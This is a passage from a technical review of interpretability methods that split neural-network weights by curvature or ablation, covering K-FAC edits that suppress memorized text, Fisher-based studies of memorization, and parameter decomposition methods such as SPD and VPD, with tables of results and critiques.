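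This assumption can fail badly. Suppose that an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first has a score 10 higher than the second. The first token's share of the attention is p = 0.99995. The derivative of p with respect to the difference in scores is p(1 − p), or about 0.000045. A linear estimate from this derivative is that removing the difference entirely would change p by about 0.00045, but p would actually fall to 0.5, a change about 1,100 times as large. A gradient method could therefore miss an example's use of the weights behind this difference because p is so close to 1. Methods that find components by ablation don't depend on this assumption in the same way. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses one such method to split a network's weights into sparsely used parts.

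Chrisman and colleagues call it "somewhat surprising" that local gradients work as well as they do. As supporting evidence, they cite earlier work in which first-order estimates correctly identified which activations to change. They suspect that large models have so many spare weights that the loss landscape stays simple over long distances, and they hope that averaging over random references smooths out some irregularities. They accept that some directions may curve too much for the method to work.

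*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) is the most relevant test on a larger language model. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instructions and responses by training 2.2 million added weights, then computed the gradient of the training loss for each document and expressed it in the main eigenvectors of an approximate Fisher matrix. Each entry was divided by the square root of the curvature along its eigenvector so that steep directions wouldn't dominate. A sparse decomposition of the results gave 500 directions, or "atoms".

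Rosser measured each atom's coherence by averaging the cosines between the gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1, and he considers most of the rest to be noise or overly broad mixtures. The best ones corresponded to kinds of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and arithmetic.

Rosser then moved the weights along five selected atoms, in both directions and by up to 20 times the smallest step. He measured how often the responses to 100 prompts had a certain form:

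| Behavior | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered list | 58% | 59% | 8% |
| Asking for missing input | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Yes-or-no answer | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code block | 42% | 58% | 28% |

The bulleted-list result shows that a direction found from gradients can still have a strong effect when the step along it is large. But for numbered lists, steps in opposite directions produced changes of +1 and −50 percentage points, which would have been equal and opposite if the first-order approximation held throughout. Rosser suggests that the behavior was already near its ceiling, which is plausible because numbered lists suited only about 60 of the prompts.

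The decreases are weaker evidence, since damaging the model in almost any way could stop it from producing a particular format. At large step sizes, the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent. With the atom for missing input, the model stopped asking for the input and answered "Okay." Rosser didn't compare the atoms with random directions of the same length or measure how well the model still performed other tasks. The experiment therefore shows that some of the directions control behavior, but not that they are modules.

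## Splitting language-model weights by curvature

L3D and *Gradient Atoms* find directions in which to move a network's weights. One can also split the trained weights themselves by writing a weight matrix as a sum of components and sorting them by curvature. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) does this to language models with up to 7 billion weights. Removing the flattest components from a few layers made the models recite far less memorized text and do worse at arithmetic, but left them about as good at logical reasoning as before.

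### K-FAC for one layer

The method relies on K-FAC, which several of the earlier methods also used. Take a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W. Draw an answer from the model's own predictions, and let g be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the layer's output Wa. If the weights change by a matrix D, the output changes by Da and the log-probability by about gᵀDa. The Fisher curvature along D is the average of the square of this change,

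E[(gᵀDa)²],

where E stands for the average over inputs and answers.

Now choose D = uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. This component reads the input along v and writes to the output along u. Since gᵀuvᵀa = (g·u)(a·v), its curvature is

E[(g·u)²(a·v)²] ≈ E[(g·u)²] · E[(a·v)²].

The right-hand side depends on only two matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] for the inputs and G = E[ggᵀ] for the output gradients. They are usually called covariances, although they are computed without subtracting the mean. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, the curvature along uvᵀ is λμ. K-FAC approximates the layer's Fisher matrix by G ⊗ A, whose eigenvectors are the components uvᵀ. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, the exact Fisher matrix has a trillion entries, while A and G together have two million.

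*AI Engram* (2026) sets out K-FAC's two assumptions, that layers don't interact and that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients. The Interaction Basis makes the same assumptions.

The second assumption can hide modules inside a layer. Suppose half of the inputs lie along e₁ and have output gradients along e₁, while the other half do the same along e₂. The layer then has two separate channels. The exact curvature is ½ along e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ, and 0 along the two components that would connect the channels. But A and G are both half the identity matrix, so K-FAC assigns a curvature of ¼ to each of the four components. It gives the same result for a layer in which every input direction affects every output direction.

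### Removing the flat components

The edit has five steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of text and compute A and G for the chosen weight matrix.
2. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A and uᵢ of G, with their eigenvalues μⱼ and λᵢ.
3. Compute the coefficients Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The weight matrix is then the sum of all the components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ.
4. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ, and keep them in descending order until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature.
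5. Set the other coefficients to zero and add up what remains.

For example, take

```
A = | 5  4 |    G = | 4  0 |    W = | 3  1 |
    | 4  5 |        | 0  1 |        | 2  0 |
```

The eigenvalues of A are 9 along (1, 1)/√2 and 1 along (1, −1)/√2, which gives four components:

| Output direction | Input direction | Coefficient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 | 2.83 | 36 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 9 |
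| (1, 0) | (1, −1)/√2 | 1.41 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1)/√2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The total curvature is 50. The first component alone accounts for more than 60% of it, so a threshold of 60% removes the other three and leaves

```
| 2  2 |
| 0  0 |
```

A threshold of 90% would also keep the second component and leave (1, 1) in the bottom row.

Merullo and colleagues used a threshold of 60% for language models. They don't report how many components this removed, but it could be nearly all of them. If the curvatures of a million components fell off as 1/i, the steepest 3,200 or so (about 0.3%) would account for 60% of the total.

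The ranking ignores the size of the coefficients. Setting a coefficient C to zero should change the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½C²λμ, so a steep component with a tiny coefficient can matter less than a flatter one with a large coefficient. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the edit on a model with a billion weights, proposes ranking the components by C²λμ instead. The project page lists only the results expected from the original paper, so it doesn't yet confirm them.

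### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier work had linked memorization to high curvature, so it is surprising that removing flat components would suppress memorization. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, gave false labels to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and trained a network until it had memorized them. The loss was more sharply curved around a randomly chosen mislabeled image than around a randomly chosen correctly labeled one 97.4% of the time.

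Averaging can reverse this order. Suppose a model has memorized 100 items. The loss on each item has a curvature of 100 along that item's own direction and zero along the other items' directions. The items also share a mechanism, which has a curvature of 5 on each item.

| | An item's own direction | The shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature on that item | 100 | 5 |
| Curvature on any other item | 0 | 5 |
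| Average over the 100 items | 1 | 5 |

An item's own direction is 20 times as steep as the shared one for that item, but only a fifth as steep when averaged over all items. Merullo and colleagues therefore expect the steepest components of the averaged matrix to belong to shared mechanisms, and the flattest to memorized items and other rarely used patterns.

The order of the components doesn't guarantee that the edit will work. In this example, the total curvature is 100 × 1 + 5 = 105. A 60% threshold would require keeping 63, so the edit would keep the shared direction and 58 of the 100 memorized ones. Averaging lowers each memorized direction's rank, but it doesn't reduce the combined share of the curvature from all the memorized directions. The edit can remove most of them only if shared mechanisms account for most of the total or if most memorized items are missing from the sample.

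Sampling probably helps a lot in practice. The researchers estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a language model's training data. A memorized passage outside the sample adds nothing to A or G, so a direction used only for that passage would look completely flat.

The evidence that single items are sharp is also indirect. Garg and colleagues measured how the loss curves when an image's pixels change, while the edit depends on how it curves when the weights change. They also had to average the curvature over all of training to get reliable scores. By the end of training, a memorized item may not be sharp, because curvature shrinks as predictions become more confident. With two possible answers, the Fisher curvature with respect to the difference between their scores falls from 0.25 to 0.001 as the probability of one answer rises from 0.5 to 0.999. Memorized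 text may therefore look flat even without any averaging.

### Reciting memorized text

Merullo and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public. They collected 1,000 passages from that data where the model, given 64 tokens, correctly predicted the next 48. They also collected 512 historical quotes whose last eight tokens the model could supply.

Before editing the weights, the researchers measured how strongly memorized and ordinary text activated the input directions of different components. At the input to one MLP layer, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the steepest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text did. These differences are consistent with the averaging account, but both kinds of text activate directions in both parts of the spectrum.

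They then edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 MLP layers, in the two weight matrices that read each layer's input. For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that learns which individual weights to switch off. It needs a list of passages to forget and trains on half of the 1,000 passages. A third edit removed small singular values from the weight matrices, which requires no data at all. The table shows how often the model still recited a passage exactly:

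| | Passages from training data | Historical quotes | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet was not trained on the passages in the first column, but they came from the same collection as its training passages. None of the methods were trained or tuned on the quotes. BalancedSubnet left most of the quotes intact, while the curvature edit suppressed most of them without a list of what to forget. However, Goodfire, the company where the researchers work, acknowledges in its summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, that they used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

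The singular value edit did almost as well, which weakens the case that curvature is essential. The gap was wider in a smaller model, OLMo-2 1B, which still recited 27.7% of the quotes after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular value edit. The researchers suggest that the largest singular vectors happen to line up with the steep directions, but they didn't test this directly. They also report no comparison with removing the same number of components at random.

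Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The edit noticeably worsens the model's predictions, raising perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84. This corresponds to an increase of 0.18 in the loss, almost twice the increase that Bushnaq and colleagues called relatively large in their tests of the Local Interaction Basis.

After the curvature edit, the model usually still wrote coherent text, whereas BalancedSubnet often made it repeat the word "measure" when it reached a memorized passage. The curvature-edited model continued the first line of *Harry Potter* almost correctly but placed Privet Drive in London. It still recited the start of the US Constitution. The Constitution is quoted so often that the weights used to recite it may well count as shared, though one example can't establish this.

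Some memorized text also came back when the prompts changed. After the curvature edit, the model reproduced an average of 6.6 tokens of a passage, but 13.3 when the researchers shifted the prompt's position. For BalancedSubnet, the average rose from 4.6 to about 10. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memories, and they expect further training to restore some of them.

### False labels in image classifiers

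Image classifiers allow a clearer test of forgetting than language models, because a mislabeled image still has a true label, whereas a forgotten passage has no single correct continuation. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, after giving 10% of the training images random labels. They computed the curvature from 10,000 training images and edited the first and last MLP layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

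| | False label on mislabeled images | True label on mislabeled images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Singular value edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The true labels of the mislabeled images reappeared after the edit, which would not have happened if the edit had simply damaged the network's response to those images. The network had evidently learned to recognize what the images showed, but the memorized labels overrode this. The recovery is the best evidence in the paper that memorization can be separated from the mechanism it interferes with. The edited network was also more accurate on new images, though still less accurate than a network trained without false labels, which reached 77.2%.

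Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They used the exact Fisher matrix of each layer, so their results don't depend on K-FAC. Their model was ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and they kept only the part of a layer's weights along its top Fisher eigenvectors.

The first test used CIFAR-10 with 500 added images of random noise, each given a random label. With about 45 eigenvectors kept in the first layer, the network classified the photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on the photographs and on the noise images rose together as more eigenvectors were kept, so the test showed no way to separate the two there.

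In the second test, they gave 10% of the photographs false labels. When they edited all the layers together, the steep directions favored the true labels only if they had computed the Fisher matrix on correctly labeled images. When they included the mislabeled images, the separation broke down, although it remained in some individual layers. Removing memorized data from a whole network may therefore require knowing in advance which data is clean.

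Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each image contributed to the curvature along each eigenvector. As the averaging account predicts, photographs contributed most in the steep directions and noise images contributed most in the flat ones. But in the network trained with false labels, mislabeled images contributed the same share of the curvature throughout the spectrum, so the averaging account doesn't explain why the edit still worked on that network.

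Removing the nine steepest directions for a single noise image lowered accuracy on the noise images as a group from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell by less than one percentage point. The network seems to have memorized the noise images with weights that many of them share, rather than with a separate direction for each. For mislabeled photographs, the same procedure left accuracy on the false labels at 99.8%.

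Another of their experiments used small transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. During training, the transformers first learned to handle new rules, then memorized the training rules and became worse at new ones. Editing the MLP in the second of three blocks recovered roughly half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced performance on the memorized ones. Editing any other layer made both worse. The researchers had to try every layer to find the one where separating the weights was useful.

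### Arithmetic, facts and logic

Merullo and colleagues ran the edited OLMo-2 7B on a wide range of tests. These are some of its scores, in percent:

| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
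| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |

Across the paper's groups of tests, the edited model's scores were 95% to 106% of the original model's on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions with a source text, 74% to 86% on facts from memory, and 66% to 74% on math. The apparent gains in logic are small. The test of true-or-false expressions has 250 questions, so a gain of 4.8 percentage points is only 12 more correct answers.

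The edit lowered the model's score on trivia questions by 13 points when it had to recall the answers, but by 4 points when the same questions came with a text containing the answer. The edit therefore mainly harmed the retrieval of stored facts and left the model's ability to understand the questions largely intact.

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed. This fits the averaging account, since weights used to recall a common fact affect more of the sampled text. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate, because the researchers took it from an earlier model trained on different data.

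They also compared how strongly several tasks activated the steep and flat components in the edited layers. Simple arithmetic and trivia answered from memory activated the flat components relatively more than ordinary text did, while questions with a source text and true-or-false expressions were similar to ordinary text. This pattern broadly matched how much the edit damaged each task, which makes it less likely that the edit harmed arithmetic by accident.

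### Why arithmetic suffers

In one word problem, the edited model had to add 20, 80 and 160 sheep. It wrote the same reasoning as the unedited model, word for word, and set up the right sum, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Other tests also suggest that the problem is with calculation. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the math score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

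One explanation is that the model has memorized arithmetic, much as people memorize multiplication tables. There are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, so a model could easily have seen them all in training. Goodfire favors a version of this explanation and notes that earlier research found features in language models that handle particular ranges of numbers.

However, a general method for addition would look just as flat if the model rarely used it. A mechanism with a curvature of 100 on one text in 100 and none on the rest has an average curvature of 1, the same as a memorized item in the earlier example. Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat components could contain precise and sophisticated structure for arithmetic. Fourier circuits in modular-addition networks are one example, and other researchers have found evidence of similar mechanisms in language models.

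One could separate these explanations by computing A and G on text full of arithmetic. A general mechanism for addition would then affect many examples and should move up the ranking, so repeating the edit should leave it intact. Separately memorized sums would stay near the bottom, because each would still affect only a few examples. The test sums would have to differ from those in that text.

A reader quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) suggests instead that small errors accumulate over a long calculation. This would make word problems harder. If the edited model got each step right 87% of the time, it would complete three steps correctly only 66% of the time. But the edit also caused a large drop on single additions and subtractions of two-digit numbers, where errors cannot accumulate, and the model did about as well as before on logic problems that take several steps.

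Arithmetic may also be unusually fragile, because a slightly wrong number is wrong, while a slightly odd choice of words can still lead to the right answer. BalancedSubnet's results count somewhat against this explanation, since it raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did but had much less effect on most of the arithmetic tests. However, it changed the weights very differently, switching off only about 0.15% of them in its best setting. Merullo and colleagues didn't run the arithmetic tests after the singular value edit or after random changes of the same size, so we don't know how much of the drop in arithmetic performance is specific to flat components.

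An idealized model in the work by Bernstein and colleagues shows how an edit like this could remove something useful without any memorization being involved. Their model fits noisy labels using some informative features and d uninformative ones with a variance of 1. With n training examples and r informative features, an informative feature can be told apart from the noise only if its variance exceeds

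1 + √(d / (n − r)).

If d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. An informative feature with a variance of 1.4 would mix with the uninformative ones, so removing the flat directions would also remove part of it. A mechanism for arithmetic that only weakly affects ordinary text might be lost in the same way.

### A spectrum of shared and specialized weights

The curvature edit places all the components of a weight matrix on a single scale, from those that affect predictions on most texts to those that affect predictions on few or none, rather than dividing the model into modules. Tasks use components from the whole scale in different proportions, and no gap in the scale separates memorization from reasoning.

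Components with similar curvature do not necessarily belong to the same module. Removing the flat components harms both recitation and arithmetic, but the two abilities may depend on entirely different flat components. Results for BalancedSubnet suggest that the abilities are at least partly separate, because the method cut exact recitation of the training passages to 6% while the model kept about 90% of its score on word problems. Identifying individual modules would require separating the many specialized mechanisms that the curvature edit removes all at once.

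This matters for methods that assume weights can be changed safely along flat directions. *CrispEdit* (2026) also uses K-FAC, but it restricts new edits to low-curvature directions to disturb a language model's existing abilities as little as possible. If recalling rare facts and doing arithmetic depend on those directions, an edit could damage these abilities while barely changing the average loss. Adding examples of them to the data used to compute the curvature would offer some protection, but only for the abilities someone thought to include.

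A ranking by curvature can't show which components work together, and finding modules among the flat components requires knowing this. Goodfire has also tested using K-FAC to measure similarity when grouping components found by another method.

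## Checking curvature against components found by ablation

The components in Goodfire's test came from parameter decomposition, an approach that several of the researchers behind the Interaction Basis and L3D have pursued since early 2025. It expresses a network's weights as a sum of components and identifies which of them are needed for each input. Newer versions do this by ablation, counting a component as unnecessary for an input if removing some or all of it leaves the output unchanged.

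Curvature measures the effect of a small change to a component, which can be very different from the effect of removing it. Suppose two components each contribute 1 to a sum s, and the network outputs s or 1, whichever is smaller. Then s = 2 and the output is 1. A small change to either component has no effect, so the curvature along both is zero. Removing either component also leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Only a test that removes both together can detect that the output depends on having at least one of them.

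### From gradients to ablation

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), still relied on gradients. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced it in January 2025. APD trains a set of components, each as large as the network's entire list of weights. The components should add up to the trained weights, any one input should need only a few of them, and each should be simple, which in practice means low-rank matrices in few layers. Training repeats three steps:

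1. Run the network on a batch of inputs and use the gradients of its outputs to estimate how much each component matters for each input.
2. Add up only the highest-scoring components and run the inputs through a network with these weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring the outputs closer to the original ones, while keeping their sum close to the trained weights and their ranks low.

An estimate like the one in step 1 is a form of curvature. To first order, removing a component P changes the outputs by −JP, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The squared length of this change is PᵀJᵀJP, and JᵀJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error on that example. APD therefore estimated the effect of completely removing a component by extrapolating from the local curvature along it.

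APD worked on small networks with known mechanisms. One network computed a separate nonlinear function of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons, and APD found components that matched the individual functions. Removing half of the components at random hardly changed the output as long as the researchers kept the components for the active inputs. Otherwise, the error rose sharply. Some components also contained part of a second function. This happened more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers, although APD still found components that spanned both layers.

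APD was too computationally demanding and too fragile for larger networks. In the worst case, its memory use grows with the square of the number of weights. It also needed extensive tuning, and one suspected reason was that gradients become unreliable when attention is saturated. In the earlier example of a saturated attention head, the linear estimate was too small by a factor of about 1,100.

In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced APD with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). They dropped gradient-based estimates of a component's causal importance because these are often inaccurate. They also replaced APD's large components with subcomponents, each a rank-1 matrix uvᵀ within a single weight matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

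SPD trains small neural networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g = 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g = 0, it can end up anywhere between fully present and fully removed. Training penalizes both changes in the output and high values of g, so g should stay high only where ablation would do damage.

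In the example with two components, setting both values of g to 0 fails because half of the time the random masks bring the sum below 1. Setting one g to 1 and the other to 0 always preserves the output. SPD would therefore arbitrarily count one component as important and the other as unused. The same could happen with the snout and ear detectors if either one alone is enough to identify the breed. A component with a causal importance of zero on an input may still be active, but the network can do without it on that input.

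SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones. But these were all toy models, and the researchers already knew which subcomponents belonged together.

### Why random ablation was not enough

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete language model and found that random ablation could greatly underestimate the worst case. Suppose a network has 10,000 subcomponents that it doesn't need for some input. Half of them raise an output by 0.01 each and half lower it by 0.01, so their effects cancel. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.3, but removing only the subcomponents that lower it raises it by 50.

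Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging values of r and trains the decomposition to withstand them. It also uses random masks, as SPD did. VPD still uses gradients, but only to find ablations. It then measures their effects by running the ablated network.

VPD makes two other changes. It treats any difference between the trained weights and the sum of the subcomponents as an extra component that always counts as unimportant. The components then sum exactly to the trained weights, and the extra one should contain no essential computation. VPD also penalizes subcomponents that are important too often. A subcomponent that is important half of the time gets a larger penalty than two that are each important a quarter of the time, which discourages packing two unrelated circuits into one subcomponent.

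The example with 10,000 subcomponents also shows why requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with circuits in superposition, every unused circuit adds a little noise. An unrestricted search could combine this noise into a large error on a single input, even if the decomposition had correctly identified every circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate decompositions with a search that must use the same masks on all the texts in a batch. This favors finding systematic flaws over errors specific to one text.

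### A decomposed language model

The model has four layers and 67 million weights. VPD divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 remained in use after training, and an average token needed 205 of them. The network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, judging by its published dimensions, which is about eight times as many as the model.

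*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the loss on new text with different parts of the decomposition in place:

| Weights in use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Random ablation of unimportant subcomponents | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute. The important subcomponents therefore reproduce much of the model's basic behavior but lose most of what it gained later in training.

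The adversarial test is harder. It measures the KL divergence from the original predictions after a search for the worst ablation, and the search can remove only what VPD considers unimportant:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the tokens that the original model favors typically keep less than half their probability. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the ablated model is much worse than a uniform guess. The researchers don't know how much robustness a decomposition should have, but they expect VPD could achieve substantially more.

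One prediction shows what adversarial ablation adds. The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that reproduces this prediction, first without adversarial ablation and then with it.

| | Without adversarial search | With adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" using only these | 0.895 | 1.000 |
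| Probability under adversarial ablation of the rest | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form a plausible circuit. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and two detect that "lost" is often followed by a pronoun. Together, the six are enough to produce the answer, but they can't suppress the other parts of the model that would predict something else. So a small set of weights can reproduce a behavior without being the full mechanism. The Hessian methods may similarly find a few steep directions and miss the rest of a module.

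VPD treats the weight matrices in attention layers like any others, so its subcomponents can span several heads, and most query and key subcomponents in the second layer do. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each important on more than 96% of tokens, together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing their contribution to the attention scores eliminated this pattern in every head that had shown it clearly. Measuring one head at a time, as Wang and colleagues did with the learning coefficient, would capture only part of this mechanism at a time. The division into heads is less misleading for another mechanism, which responds to phrases such as "it is" and "there is" and lies mostly in one head and partly in a second.

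The model used about the same number of VPD's subcomponents when the researchers provided anywhere from half to four times the original number. NPEFF's components, by contrast, tended to split as their number increased. VPD's stable count is good evidence that its subcomponents aren't just a product of how many were provided, although even the smallest run provided almost twice as many as the model used.

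To test model editing, the researchers rewrote one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon with the letter "o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same effect with less disruption elsewhere. They had picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed specific to emoticons.

VPD's developers wrote in their announcement that parameter decomposition was more or less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about, but their paper expects the method to need improvement as models grow. One reader objected that VPD seems to depend on components that matter for only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding, such as any behind deception, might be active much more often. One of the developers replied that VPD can find components in constant use, as it did for attention to recent tokens. But he agreed that it would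 struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. L3D and NPEFF similarly can't separate mechanisms that every example uses together.

The adversarial results are a stronger reason to doubt the claim. They come from a small model, and VPD's labels already fail under a moderately long search.

### Grouping components by use or by curvature

Each subcomponent lies within one weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans several matrices has to be assembled from parts. VPD does this by coactivation, grouping subcomponents that the model needs for the same tokens. It tries to minimize the total of

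s(log₂ k + αr)

over all groups. Here s is the number of tokens for which at least one member of the group is important, r is the number of members, k is the number of groups, and α sets the penalty for large groups.

Suppose that two subcomponents are important on the same 100 tokens. If they are kept separate, their description length is 200 log₂ k + 200α. Merging them halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If they are instead important on different tokens, merging them doubles the second term and barely reduces the first.

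This procedure compares importance only at the same position in the text, so it could miss an induction head, whose query and key may be important at different positions. Gradient similarity also worked poorly for induction.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, published on Goodfire's site, Mayner tested whether curvature would group subcomponents better. The test used 20 small networks that other researchers had already decomposed, 15 with SPD and 5 with VPD. Mayner kept the subcomponents fixed, changed only how their similarity was measured, and gave the clustering algorithm the correct number of groups.

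The main score is the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of grouping the same items. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The other score is the probability that a pair of subcomponents from the same mechanism is rated more similar than a pair from different mechanisms. Random ratings would score 0.5.

| Similarity measure | Adjusted Rand index | Correct ranking of pairs |
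|---|---|---|
| Coactivation, using exact importance values | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Coactivation, counting importance above 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| Coactivation, counting importance above 0.01 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Full K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Tangent field, another gradient-based measure | 0.211 | 0.870 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.422 |

Mayner had predicted that Fisher cosine would beat coactivation, and the write-up reports that it didn't, which makes selective reporting less likely. But nobody appears to have reviewed the work, and it wrongly expands VPD as "variational" parameter decomposition.

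The result for Fisher cosine is weak evidence about the Fisher matrices in methods such as NPEFF. Fisher cosine uses only the gradients on the output side of a subcomponent, so it ignores which inputs activate the subcomponent, whereas NPEFF's gradients also depend on the layer's input. In artificial tests where subcomponents had independent triggers but the same effect on the output, coactivation outperformed Fisher cosine by 0.484.

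Full K-FAC uses both sides and is a fairer representative of curvature. It averaged 0.248 overall but scored 0.800 on the VPD networks, which implies an average of only about 0.06 on the SPD networks. K-FAC normally treats layers as independent, which could make it hard to match subcomponents in different layers. But this can't fully explain the gap, because the VPD networks also have mechanisms that span two layers.

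K-FAC also ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time, so its similarities contain much more information than its Rand index suggests. Clustering is difficult because almost all pairs come from different mechanisms. For example, 100 mechanisms of two subcomponents each would give 100 pairs from the same mechanism and 19,800 from different ones. At K-FAC's accuracy, about 1,150 pairs from different mechanisms would outrank the average pair from the same mechanism. A different clustering algorithm might make better use of the same similarities.

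Coactivation had two advantages in this comparison. First, it records which subcomponents the network needs for each input, while K-FAC averages over all inputs. Second, SPD and VPD had trained the subcomponents to make causal importance as sparse as possible. Each mechanism in these toy networks handles one input feature, so if training succeeds, its subcomponents become important exactly when that feature is active, and coactivation should recover the groups almost automatically.

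The score still depends on the threshold. Counting importance above 0.01, the default in VPD's clustering procedure, lowered it to 0.761.

Fisher cosine did better on 27 artificial decompositions with known groups, where it scored 0.361 and K-FAC scored 0.314. Both versions of coactivation scored about zero. Mayner regards this as a special case because coactivation contained no useful signal there. Across a wider set of constructed cases, Fisher cosine beat coactivation by an average of 0.161, but the confidence interval ran from −0.026 to 0.336. Curvature may help when causal importance is uninformative, but these tests don't show how often that happens in trained networks.

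### The same comparison on a language model

Mayner also applied the similarity measures to VPD's decomposition of the 67-million-weight language model. The original plan required test texts from documents that did not appear in the other splits, but the dataset doesn't record which document each text came from. Mayner therefore wrote a new protocol that divided the data by text sequence, and finalized it before computing any test results.

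No one knows the model's true mechanisms, so the main test measured how well the model preserved its predictions when only some groups remained active. Mayner summarized this as the area under a KL divergence curve, where lower is better. With 1,024 groups, K-FAC's area was 0.0109 larger than coactivation's, and the tangent field's was 0.0129 larger. A control that ignored the direction of the gradients did better than both, with an area only 0.0070 larger than coactivation's. The directional information in K-FAC and the tangent field evidently didn't help find groups that preserve the model's predictions.

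The next tests covered two behaviors: closing brackets and other delimiters, and choosing possessive pronouns. For example, the model should follow "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Mayner switched off all the subcomponents and then restored only the groups selected for this prediction. The coactivation groups recovered 99.9% of the lost log-probability, while the K-FAC groups recovered 0.1%. Removing the selected coactivation groups from the full model also lowered the probability of the correct token much more than removing the selected K-FAC groups did.

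However, removing the coactivation groups did far more damage to unrelated predictions than removing the tangent-field groups. On the delimiter prompts, the KL divergence for these predictions was 6.18 higher on average. Since KL divergence can't be negative, removing the coactivation groups must have caused an average divergence of about 6 or more, which is over half the largest divergence that a uniform guess could produce. Their removal seems to break much of the model, which would also explain why the correct token becomes so unlikely.

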